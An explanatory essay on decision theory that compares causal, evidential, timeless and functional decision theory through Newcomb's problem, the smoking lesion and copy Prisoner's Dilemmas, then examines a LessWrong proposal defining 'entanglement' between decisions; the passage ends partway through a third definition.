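# Extending causal decision theory toward timeless decision theory: is the extension conservative, and is it well-defined?

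## What do causal decision theory and Newcomblike games look like?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. Its two standard rules are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent who follows CDT chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility, while an agent who follows EDT chooses the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. Philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, and they still disagree about whether it gets that puzzle right.

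Newcomblike games, named after Newcomb's problem, are decision problems in which something in the world depends on how the agent decides, although her act does not cause it. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) to do better in these games. In TDT, the agent chooses as if setting the output of the computation she implements. A later proposal moves toward TDT by keeping the machinery of causal decision theory (CDT) and adding one relation, entanglement, between decisions that come from the same function. This extension may not be conservative, meaning that it may change what CDT already settles instead of only adding vocabulary. Its definitions also may not determine an answer.

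### Expected utility and the word "if"

An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. For example, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam, with figures from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Passing after studying has utility 1, failing after studying −8, passing without studying 5, and failing without studying −2. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

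The student would be making a mistake if she used dominance to conclude that she shouldn't study, because studying changes her chance of passing. Not studying dominates studying, meaning that it is better in every state of the world (5 against 1 if she passes, −2 against −8 if she fails). But dominance is a reliable guide only when the states are independent of the acts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the whole dispute between evidential and causal decision theory to the kind of independence required. Evidential theorists require probabilistic independence, causal theorists require causal independence, and each side accuses the other of something like the student's mistake.

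As formulas, with the sum running over the possible outcomes o and U(o) for the utility of each:

EDT: choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the conditional probability P(o and a) divided by P(a), and it is defined only if the agent gives the act a nonzero probability. P(o | do(a)) is the probability of o after an outside intervention sets the act to a. The do notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Structural counterfactuals* (2013) equates the second formula with CDT and dismisses EDT in a footnote, on the grounds that its pitfalls are too well documented to need discussion.

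*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) with an agent who may take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer. EDT evaluates acts using the first kind of conditional, the indicative, and CDT using the second, the counterfactual.

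CDT is older than this notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that the agent use probabilities of conditionals such as "if I did this, that would happen". Brian Skyrms and Lewis later built versions that sum over hypotheses about what the agent can and cannot influence. The versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold. The graphical version matters most here because TDT and its relatives modify the graph.

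### Causal graphs and the smoking lesion

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, without loops, plus a probability for each variable given its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. Intervening on a variable means erasing the arrows into it and setting its value, while leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) presents EDT and CDT as the same calculation on the same graph, except that the CDT agent first cuts the arrows into her own decision.

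The smoking lesion, a problem due to Skyrms, shows what the cut achieves. In an imaginary world smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes people to love smoking and also causes lung cancer, and this accounts for the whole correlation between the two. The agent would enjoy smoking and can neither detect the lesion nor do anything about it. Her graph has one arrow from lesion to smoking and one from lesion to cancer, so

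P(lesion, smoking, cancer) = P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

An observer who sees someone smoke should raise the probability that she has the lesion, and therefore the probability that she gets cancer. An intervention on smoking removes the middle factor, P(smoking | lesion). The probabilities of the lesion and of cancer then stay the same, so P(cancer | do(smoking)) = P(cancer).

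*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a numerical version with a gene in place of the lesion. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. She puts the chance of cancer at 80% if she smokes and 20% if she does not. By the evidential formula, smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −2, so an EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent uses the same probability of cancer, c, for both acts. Smoking is then worth 1 − 10c and abstaining −10c, so she smokes. Here CDT looks clearly better, because the abstainer gives up a pleasure to avoid evidence of cancer without lowering her chance of getting it.

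Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice that desire. Smoking then gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion, so EDT too permits her to smoke. This is a decent reply, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same defence can yield a version of EDT on which the agent takes both boxes, which is a problem for anyone attracted to EDT by its answer to the two-box puzzle.

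Altair prefers an example with a different illness, because readers who know that smoking causes cancer find it hard to consult their intuitions. In his example, a parasite called toxoplasma makes people fond of cats and sometimes makes them ill. An EDT agent chooses to adore cats only if the ratio of the pleasure to the harm of illness is greater than the difference between the probability of illness given that she adores cats and the probability given that she doesn't. Altair objects that she shouldn't need any such condition.

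### Counterfactuals in three steps

A plain intervention predicts what an act would bring about. Often one also has evidence about the particular case and wants to know what would have happened in that case had something been different. For this Pearl uses a structural model, which contains more than a graph with probabilities. Each variable has an equation that fixes its value from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors, and the uncertainty lies in those factors. Pearl then computes a counterfactual as follows:

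1. Update. Revise the probabilities of the background factors in the light of the evidence.
2. Intervene. Replace the equation for the variable in the "if" clause with the supposed value.
3. Predict. Work out the result in the altered model, using the revised probabilities.

Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, gives a small example in which a fire needs oxygen and a struck match, and two independent fair coins determine whether each is present. Intervening to strike the match produces fire with probability 1/2, the chance of oxygen. If we observe that nothing is burning, we can rule out one of the four equally likely combinations, the one with both oxygen and a struck match. Only one of the remaining three includes oxygen, so the chance of fire if someone had struck the match is 1/3. If the second coin always copies the first, the intervention still gives 1/2, but the counterfactual gives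 zero, because the absence of fire now means there was no oxygen.

Both kinds of reasoning from the previous pair of formulas are special cases of this procedure. Without the second step it reduces to ordinary conditioning, and without the first it reduces to a plain intervention, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the answers depend strongly on the details of the model, including how the background noise enters. Two people can therefore agree on every observable frequency and still disagree about a counterfactual.

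A CDT agent can use the same three steps. She first updates on everything she knows before choosing. Her act enters only at the second step, as something she sets, so she never infers anything about the past from it. This helped her in the smoking case.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He has gone away, and she knows all of this.

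| | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the causal graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for a CDT agent, her predisposition causes both her act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the opaque box. The smoking lesion has the same common-cause structure. Let p be her probability, given everything she knows, that the box is full. Intervening on her act cuts the arrow from her predisposition to the act and leaves p unchanged. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every p from 0 to 1.

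An EDT agent lets the probability vary with the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. With these prizes and a predictor equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, she takes one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%.

The probability p drops out in Newcomb's problem, but this does not hold for CDT in general. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a choice among three boxes in which the contents of a red and a green box depend on a prediction. An agent who thinks all the predictions equally likely prefers red. Once she notices that she is about to take red, she should expect the predictor to have foreseen it, and in that case green holds more, so her ranking changes as she deliberates. Newcomb's problem has no such instability.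 CDT gives the same answer there for every p, so its critics cannot blame that answer on a badly chosen probability.

The case for two-boxing can also be made without formulas. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped fill the boxes and can signal which choice would pay better. The friend will recommend taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent knows the advice before she receives it. It would be odd to trust the friend completely and still take only one box.

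### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

A game can be Newcomblike without a predictor. One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma played by two exact copies, who reason the same way, have the same information and have no contact. Each chooses to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
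|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

The numbers in the table are the agent's own payoffs. Her act has no causal influence on the copy, so a CDT agent assigns a fixed probability q to the copy cooperating. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3q, and defecting has an expected payoff of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, so she defects. The copy reasons identically and also defects, so each receives 1, though each would have received 3 if both had cooperated.

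Conditional probabilities favor cooperation instead. Given either choice, her exact copy certainly makes the same one, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 3 and defecting has 1. Cooperation still has the higher evidential value with an imperfect copy if the other player matches her with probability r greater than 5/7, whichever choice she makes.

Lewis observed in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma of this sort is a Newcomb problem for each player. Yudkowsky and Soares make the correspondence exact by choosing payoffs of $1,000,000, $0, $1,001,000 and $1,000, which turns the table above into the table for the two boxes. The copy's cooperation corresponds to the full box, and the player's own defection corresponds to taking the extra $1,000. With copies, though, it is harder to attribute the correlation to a predictor's strange powers, since two runs of one procedure on the same input will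 agree for the same reason that two working calculators do.

### Does being richer show that one-boxing is rational?

One-boxers typically leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Two-boxers accept this but deny that it shows one-boxing to be rational. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the case to air travel, where people who fly business class are on average richer than people who fly economy, but nobody concludes that an expensive ticket makes its buyer rich. On this view, the successful one-boxer took $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, while the typical two-boxer took $1,000 when the only alternative was nothing. Two-boxers conclude that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that the reward does not make one-boxing rational.

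Causal theorists can also tell an agent how to become rich if she can still influence the prediction. She should make herself into the sort of person who takes one box, because that causes the predictor to fill it. On this position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, cultivating the disposition is rational but the act it later produces is not. Some causal theorists see no problem with this. Yudkowsky and Soares count it against the theory because they think a correct theory of choice should not advise people to stop using it.

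They also answer the charge that the game is rigged. A game can be designed to reward a foolish rule, for instance if a predictor pays only those who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to his forecast of the act, however the agent reaches the decision, so any agent who predictably takes one box collects the million. In their words, the problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers." This is a fair reply, but it doesn't refute the business-class argument, since a two-boxer can accept it and still ask what the agent gains by leaving $1,000 behind once the predictor has gone.

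One-boxers and two-boxers predict the same winnings but disagree about which comparison should guide the choice, so the size of the winnings cannot settle their dispute. Two-boxers compare the two acts with the contents of the box held fixed, and by that measure every one-boxer forgoes $1,000. One-boxers compare the outcomes for agents who decide differently, and let the contents vary with the decision.

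EDT permits the second comparison, but it also lets the lesion vary with the decision to smoke. Yudkowsky's case for a third option starts from a difference between the two problems that a CDT agent herself would recognise. Before the predictor makes his forecast, she would accept a binding commitment to one-box because it would change the forecast, but she would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke because it would not change the lesion. The graphs of the two problems have the same fork, so they don't show this difference. TDT is an attempt to represent it in the graph with a "logical node" that stands for the output of the agent's computation, so that she can one-box and smoke without having committed herself beforehand.

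## How does timeless decision theory put logical dependence into a causal graph?

Yudkowsky uses the example of pocket calculators to justify adding logical nodes to causal graphs, because he needed a reason beyond the fact that they make one-boxing the right choice. An ordinary causal graph leads to wrong predictions about the calculators even when nobody has a decision to make, and adding a logical node corrects the error.

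### Two calculators with no common cause left

Suppose someone makes two copies of a letter we haven't read, then sends one to Mars and the other to Venus in sealed envelopes. If we open the Mars envelope, we learn what is in the Venus one, although neither affects the other, because both copies come from the same original. A causal graph represents this with an arrow from the original to each copy. If we had already read the original, we would learn nothing new about one copy by opening the other. In general, if neither of two variables causes the other, and we know all their common ancestors in the graph and nothing about their common descendants, our remaining uncertainty about the two must be independent. This follows from a rule called d-separation, and the known ancestors "screen off" one variable from the other.

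In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky replaces the envelopes with two calculators that are about to multiply 123 by 456. We inspect both completely before they leave Earth for Venus and Mars, but we don't do the multiplication ourselves. By d-separation, their displays should now be independent for us. Yet if we hear that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, we will conclude that the Venus calculator does too, even before light could travel between them. The displays are still correlated, and no unobserved physical cause is left to explain the correlation. The only relevant thing we didn't know was the product of 123 and 456, so Yudkowsky adds a node for it, with an arrow to each display. *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) repeats the argument with calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune.

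In a similar example from Altair, Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers, who have never had contact, each build a multiplying machine and enter the same two six-digit numbers. Before anyone computes the product, we think its third digit is equally likely to be odd or even. If the graph doesn't connect the machines, the probability that the Mayan machine's third digit is even, given that the Chinese machine's is odd, stays at 0.5 when it should be close to zero.

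One might suspect that the graph merely lacks some physical detail. Altair adds the physical states of the machines, s₁ and s₂, and a possible common cause c of those states. For the outputs o₁ and o₂ this gives

P(o₁, o₂, s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂) × Σ P(s₁ | c) × P(s₂ | c) × P(c)

with the sum running over the values of c. The sum equals P(s₁, s₂), so dividing by it leaves

P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂)

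Once we know the states of the machines, the common cause no longer correlates the outputs, so they are independent again. Learning more about the hardware therefore doesn't help.

Timeless decision theory adds a logical node to the graph, which represents our uncertainty about a fact of logic or mathematics. Such uncertainty about the unknown output of a known computation is called logical uncertainty. For the Chinese and Mayan machines, the node is the product they both compute, and it is a common parent of their outputs. Each machine can then err separately, for example because of a faulty carrying mechanism, which would be impossible if we merged the outputs into one variable. Say each shows the correct parity 99% of the time. After seeing an odd digit on the Chinese machine, we should give the Mayan machine a probability of 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802 of showing an odd digit as well. We can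 also reason from the displays to the product. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, we conclude that the product is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator made an error.

This is a convincing argument about prediction, but it is incomplete. Standard probability theory assigns every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so it doesn't specify what an agent with limited time should believe about a product she hasn't worked out. Altair lists the source of these probabilities as an open problem. TDT also requires the agent to intervene on a logical node, which prediction does not. "If 123 × 456 were 56,089" is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause could not be true, and the calculator example is no reason to think that we can evaluate such conditionals.

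### From calculators to decisions

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky extends the argument to an agent and her predictor. Suppose the agent is a computer program. She has read her source code and knows that the predictor has a copy and intends to run it, but she doesn't yet know what she will decide. Her act and the prediction are still correlated for her, although neither causes the other and she has observed their physical common causes. By the same reasoning as for the calculators, the graph must have an unobserved node above both, which Yudkowsky identifies as the output of her decision computation. He invites anyone who doubts this to produce another causal graph that fits the same facts.

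Such a graph is easy to draw for a human agent. She cannot read her own brain, so an unobserved physical trait could explain the correlation, and the CDT agent's graph treats her "predisposition" as a trait of this kind. The argument is therefore much stronger for programs than for people. A defender of TDT can still say that a person's decision is the output of a computation, and that the predictor succeeds by working out what that output will be.

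Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes TDT as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", which includes the output of every other instance and simulation of that computation. The agent does this in three steps.

The agent first factors her uncertainty into a causal graph, drawn so that whatever she doesn't know enters through independent background factors. The graph includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations, including the computation she is now carrying out.

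She then conditions on the known starting state of that computation, including her preferences. This screens off the outside influences that made her the agent she is. TDT thus has the tickle defence built in. In the smoking lesion, she already knows before she decides that she has a taste for cigarettes. Yudkowsky accepts that the theory, as he formulated it, does not cover an agent who cannot observe her own utility function.

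Finally, she considers each possible output in turn. She cuts the arrows into the output node, sets its value, and recalculates everything downstream. In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, and taking the rest of what she knows as given, the rule is:

TDT: choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | do(this computation outputs a)) × U(o)

The cut prevents a mistake that an agent could make when reasoning about herself. Suppose she has seven options, worth 1 to 7, and has already found that the seventh is worth 7. She then reasons about the sixth, "I always choose the best option, so if I chose this one, it would have to be worth at least 7." The inference is sound, but the sixth option is worth 6. An agent who intervenes on her output draws no conclusions about what led to it, so she avoids this mistake. Yudkowsky suggests that the intervention may also be needed to stop an infinite regress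 in which the agent has to predict her own decision before she can make it.

A TDT agent recalculates everything downstream of her computation's output, even what she has already observed. Yudkowsky's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds the agent dying in a desert and takes her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $100 on arrival. Once she has arrived, an agent who follows CDT or EDT keeps the money. A TDT agent pays, because she reasons that if her computation had output a refusal, the driver would have left her in the desert. This reasoning requires her to suppose that she is not in the city, although she can see that she is.

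### Newcomb's problem with a logical node

In the TDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, the output of her computation replaces the predisposition in the CDT agent's graph. Arrows run from this output to her act and to the prediction, and an independent background factor makes the prediction wrong 1% of the time.

Setting the output to "one box" makes her take one box and makes the predictor expect this with probability 0.99. Setting it to "two boxes" makes her take both and leaves the opaque box full only if the predictor has erred. The expected utilities are therefore $990,000 and $11,000, the same as an EDT agent gets from conditional probabilities, and she takes one box. If she instead intervened on her act in this graph, she would cut the arrow from the output to the act and leave the prediction unchanged, and two-boxing would again be worth $1,000 more. Adding the logical node therefore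 changes the verdict only if she intervenes on that node instead of on her act.

In TDT's graph of the lesion problem, the lesion influences the agent's tastes, her tastes influence the output, and the output determines whether she smokes. A separate arrow runs from the lesion to cancer. When she sets the output, she cuts the arrows into it, so her probability of cancer is the same whichever output she sets. She smokes because she enjoys it. The CDT agent's graphs had the same shape for this problem and Newcomb's problem. TDT can treat the two differently because its graphs include the output, which is the common cause at the top of the fork in Newcomb's problem but is partway down one branch in the lesion problem.

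A common objection is that an agent who knows she follows this reasoning can be nearly certain that the box is full, and should then take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she doesn't hold this belief fixed when she compares her options. To evaluate two-boxing, she imagines her decision function giving that output, and the prediction changes too in the imagined scenario. This reply shows that the theory doesn't undermine its own advice, but it won't persuade a two-boxer, who thinks the agent should hold the contents of the box fixed.

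### Three theories, one formula

Altair treats EDT and CDT as the same calculation on one graph, except that CDT first makes a cut in the graph, and this account extends to TDT. In all three theories the agent maximises Σ P(o | a) × U(o | a), and the theories differ only in whether and how she changes the graph before reading off the probabilities.

| Theory | Change to the graph | Decision node |
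|---|---|---|
| EDT | None | The agent's act |
| CDT | Cut the arrows into the act | The agent's act |
| TDT | Add a logical node above each group of nodes that result from the same calculation, then cut the arrows into the agent's own logical node | The output of the agent's computation |

CDT and TDT cut the graph in the same way, and Altair says the logical nodes can be regarded as an addendum to CDT. If the only arrow out of the agent's logical node goes to her own act, setting the output has the same consequences as setting the act, so the two theories agree. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, EDT also agrees with them if the act causes every correlation between itself and other variables, apart from the act's link to the agent's own decision function.

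Altair's treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma also covers an agent who isn't sure what sort of opponent she faces. She draws an arrow from the TDT node to her own choice and another to her opponent's, since he may be using TDT. She then adds further nodes above his choice for the other algorithms he might be using. To put numbers on this, take the payoffs from the game between copies (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects). Let s be the probability that the opponent runs the same computation as the agent, and k the probability that he cooperates if he doesn't. The expected payoffs are

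Cooperate: 3s + 3k(1 − s)

Defect: s + (1 + 4k)(1 − s)

The agent cooperates if s is greater than (1 + k)/(3 + k), which is 1/3 if the other algorithms never cooperate and 1/2 if they always do. When s is 1, she is playing against her copy and cooperates. When s is 0, defection dominates, as it does for a CDT agent, so she defects even against someone who she knows will cooperate whatever she does.

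Altair contrasts this with philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's work, which also extended Pearl's graphs to handle Newcomblike problems. Spohn added nodes for the agent's intentions, but in his 2003 version two players still fail to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The logical node produces cooperation because it is a parent of both players' choices.

### Functional decision theory and subjunctive dependence

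In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares restated the idea as functional decision theory (FDT). They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the universe that both add 6,288 and 1,048 subjunctively depend on the same sum, even if they share no history.

The definition distinguishes subjunctive dependence from mere correlation. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, neither colour depends on the other, because buying a different colour in Paris would have left the Tokyo calculator pink. The definition also covers ordinary causation. If the Paris calculator had displayed something else, a scribe copying its display would have written something else, so her note depends on its output both causally and subjunctively. An FDT agent considers how everything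 that subjunctively depends on her decision function's output would change if that output were different. This includes a predictor's forecast, provided he has an accurate model of her decision procedure, even if he doesn't run it himself.

Let F be the agent's decision function and x what she has observed. Leaving out its other inputs, which are her beliefs and her graph, the rule is:

FDT: choose the act a that maximises Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

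The graph contains a variable for the output of the function that the agent is using the graph to compute. She needs only a name for that output, not its value, so this is not circular. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

FDT differs from the 2009 version of TDT mainly in how the agent uses her observations. In the 2009 version, she conditions on what she knows about the rest of the universe and then recalculates whatever lies downstream of her output. In FDT, her observations determine which node she intervenes on, so if she sees y instead of x, she sets F(y) instead of F(x). In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver tries to predict F(safely in the city), and the agent sets that node once she is in the city. She no longer has to condition on her arrival and then recalculate whether she arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares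 prefer a further version in which the agent chooses a policy that specifies an act for every possible observation, and they say that this makes a difference only in certain games with several agents.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph that correctly shows what depends on her function, much as a CDT agent needs a correct graph of causes. The new vocabulary doesn't include a method for drawing this graph.

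### When do two nodes result from the same calculation?

Altair describes how a TDT agent would handle a large causal network. The agent would mark the nodes that result from calculations, group those that result from the same calculation, and place a logical node above each group. Grouping is harder for agents than for two working calculators, and it can determine what TDT recommends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the agent cooperates with an opponent whose choice she groups with her own and otherwise defects.

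Identical source code would be a clear test for sameness, but far too strict. Altair credits the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz with the idea of programs that read each other's code before they play, including one that cooperates only if its opponent has exactly the same code. This program cooperates with a copy of itself but defects against a program that differs by a single irrelevant line.

Yudkowsky uses a wider test, on which computations share a node if one can prove them equivalent. Long multiplication and repeated addition then count as the same calculation, which seems right. It is less clear what the proof has to cover. Suppose an agent cooperates with her copy while an unrelated program elsewhere cooperates in every game. Both output "cooperate", and one could in principle prove that the two outputs are equal. If she compared only these outputs, she would put the program under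 her own node. Whenever she considered defecting, she would then wrongly imagine the program defecting too, although it would cooperate whatever she did.

Many real cases are less tidy than this, and *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists several that the theory doesn't yet cover, including computations that are only uncertainly correlated and computations that reason about others in the abstract without simulating them. Altair also grants that there is no algorithm for deciding where logical nodes belong or what probabilities to assign them.

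The unconditional cooperator and the agent's copy both cooperate in this game. We can tell them apart only by asking what each would do if the agent's beliefs were different, which suggests that a better test would need to make this comparison. The entanglement proposal bases its definition on a comparison of this kind.

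## How is the idea of entangled decisions turned into a definition and a rule?

*Timelessness as a Conservative Extension of Causal Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a test that compares what two agents would do under different beliefs. LessWrong's index of posts on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) dates it to 28 May 2014 and lists its author only as "deleted". The author thought TDT often gave the right answers but nobody had formalised it satisfactorily. The post defines a relation called entanglement, which sorts the logical nodes of a causal graph into groups. It then adds a rule, CDT with entanglement (CDT+E), under which an agent chooses for every node in her own group at once.

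### The intuition: a shared past

In Newcomb's problem, the author traces both the prediction and the agent's act to the agent's earlier state, which is also their common cause in the CDT agent's graph. This account rejects the impression that the act reaches back in time to fill the opaque box. The author thinks a CDT agent goes wrong because she treats her choice as detached from her earlier state. She would like to take both boxes after the predictor has expected her to take one. If the predictor never errs, this can't happen, and she should choose between the two outcomes in which his prediction is correct.

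The shared past explains where the correlation comes from, but it can't justify one-boxing. In the smoking lesion, smoking and cancer also have a common cause in the agent's past, but she should ignore the correlation. A shared past isn't necessary either, since the Mayan and Chinese multiplying machines have none and their outputs still match.

The definition of entanglement is better than the intuition behind it because it doesn't mention the past. It depends only on whether two functions from beliefs to acts agree. Cancer is not the output of such a function, so it can't be entangled with the decision to smoke.

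In the discussion under the post, the author considered a simpler repair, which was to add arrows for correlation to the causal graph and let information about the decision travel along them. But this would bring back the smoking lesion problem. In causal modelling, a two-headed arrow usually stands for a hidden common cause, so if we leave the lesion out of the graph, we have to draw one between smoking and cancer. An agent who treated her smoking as evidence of cancer through that arrow would abstain, as an EDT agent does. She needs a way to distinguish the predictor's forecast from the cancer, such as comparing functions.

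### What the quantum comparison is worth

The author took the word "entanglement" from physics. Two particles that have interacted can give correlated results when physicists measure them far apart, although neither measurement sends a signal to the other. In the author's account, the earlier interaction gave the pair a single joint probability distribution, and the measurements only sample from it. The comparison is a useful reminder that distant events can be correlated without influencing each other, and that reasoning about them one at a time can be a mistake.

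The analogy with quantum entanglement fails because the correlation in Newcomb's problem has an ordinary common cause, the agent's earlier state. The physicist John Bell proved that, under standard assumptions, no local common cause can produce all the correlations that quantum theory predicts for entangled particles, and experiments have confirmed those predictions. The two sealed letters on Mars and Venus also have an ordinary common cause, so they are a closer model of the agent and her predictor than a pair of entangled particles.

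The comparison also fails because an experimenter can choose which measurement to make but not its result. She therefore can't use her particle to steer the other one. A CDT+E agent does choose her output, and she counts the matching outputs elsewhere as part of that choice.

Researchers disagree about whether entangled particles are a problem for CDT. Cavalcanti (2009) draws a formal analogy between the assumptions of CDT and those of a local hidden-variable theory, the kind of theory that Bell's theorem rules out. He concludes that CDT agents who give even a little credence to particular causal interpretations of quantum phenomena should bet against quantum mechanics in certain feasible games, no matter what evidence they acquire. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reject a similar charge by Ahmed and Caulton, arguing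 that Bell-type experiments are not Newcomb problems, so CDT and EDT recommend the same thing. If they are right, physical entanglement isn't an example of the kind of game that CDT+E is meant to handle. CDT+E doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it takes only the word "entangled" from physics.

### Weak and strong entanglement

The post treats an agent as a function that takes a set of beliefs and a decision and returns an act. The notation a(b, d) stands for what agent a does when she has beliefs b and faces decision d. The agent's values are part of the function, so two people with the same beliefs but different values are different functions.

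**Weak entanglement.** Agent a₁ facing d₁ and agent a₂ facing d₂ are weakly entangled if, for every b,

a₁(b, d₁) = a₂(b, d₂)

**Strong entanglement.** Agents a₁ and a₂ are strongly entangled if, for every b and every d,

a₁(b, d) = a₂(b, d)

The author wrote the definitions in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. The formulas here are reconstructed from the post's prose and, for weak entanglement, from the surviving steps of the Coq proofs. Those proofs relate a₁ and d₁ to a₂ and d₂, so weak entanglement must hold between agent-decision pairs. At one point the author writes the condition with the same d on both sides, which is the special case where the two decisions are identical. The proof steps also seem to establish two equations, while the formula here has only one, so the original may have had a second clause. Perhaps it was the same equation with its sides swapped, which would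 be redundant.

The author describes weak entanglement as meaning that each agent would do what the other is doing if they traded places and beliefs. Two weakly entangled agents can still act differently in an actual game, but only because their beliefs differ.

The phrase "for every b" distinguishes the agent's copy from the program that cooperates in every game. The agent would presumably defect if she held certain beliefs, such as the belief that she is facing a stranger. With those beliefs the copy would defect too, but the program would still cooperate, so only the copy is weakly entangled with the agent.

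When both agents face the same decision, strong entanglement is a more demanding version of weak entanglement. Otherwise, neither relation implies the other. Two people who would always act alike in a Prisoner's Dilemma are weakly entangled in it, but if one likes chocolate and the other hates it, they are not strongly entangled, because they would choose different desserts. Someone who faces the dilemma today and a dessert menu tomorrow is strongly entangled with herself, as everyone is, but her two choices are not weakly entangled, because they are different acts. Strong entanglement thus connects all of one agent's decisions and excludes anyone who would choose differently from her in any decision, while weak entanglement ignores differences that don't affect the decisions in question.

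### Why entangled nodes form classes

An agent choosing for a group of nodes needs to know exactly which nodes are in it. Weak entanglement determines this because it is an equivalence relation: it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it divides the nodes into separate classes. The author checked all three properties in Coq, and the arguments are short.

- Reflexivity: every pair is entangled with itself. For any b, a(b, d) equals a(b, d).
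- Symmetry: if a₁ facing d₁ is entangled with a₂ facing d₂, the reverse also holds. An equation that is true for every b remains true when we swap its sides.
- Transitivity: suppose a₁ facing d₁ is entangled with a₂ facing d₂, and a₂ facing d₂ with a₃ facing d₃. Take any b. Then a₁(b, d₁) equals a₂(b, d₂), which equals a₃(b, d₃). Since b was arbitrary, a₁ facing d₁ is entangled with a₃ facing d₃.

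The same arguments work for strong entanglement, with d held the same throughout.

A table shows the result more briefly. Each row fixes a decision and lists what the agent would do for each possible set of beliefs. Two pairs are weakly entangled exactly when their rows are identical, so weak entanglement is an equivalence relation. If there are m possible acts and k possible sets of beliefs, there are at most mᵏ equivalence classes, however many nodes the graph contains.

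Transitivity depends on requiring agreement on every set of beliefs. Suppose there are ten possible sets and we count two agents as entangled if they agree on at least nine. Ana and Ben might differ only on the first set, and Ben and Cal only on the second. Ana and Cal would then differ on both, so they would not be entangled, although each is entangled with Ben. A looser definition might describe people more realistically, but it wouldn't sort them into classes.

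### A variant without classes

Neither definition satisfied the author, because each gave what the author considered the wrong verdict in some game. In the discussion under the post, the author offered a third version, whose Coq definition survives in full. In this version a₁ facing d₁ and a₂ facing d₂ are entangled if, for every b,

a₁(b, d₁) = a₂(b, d₁) and a₁(b, d₂) = a₂(b, d₂)

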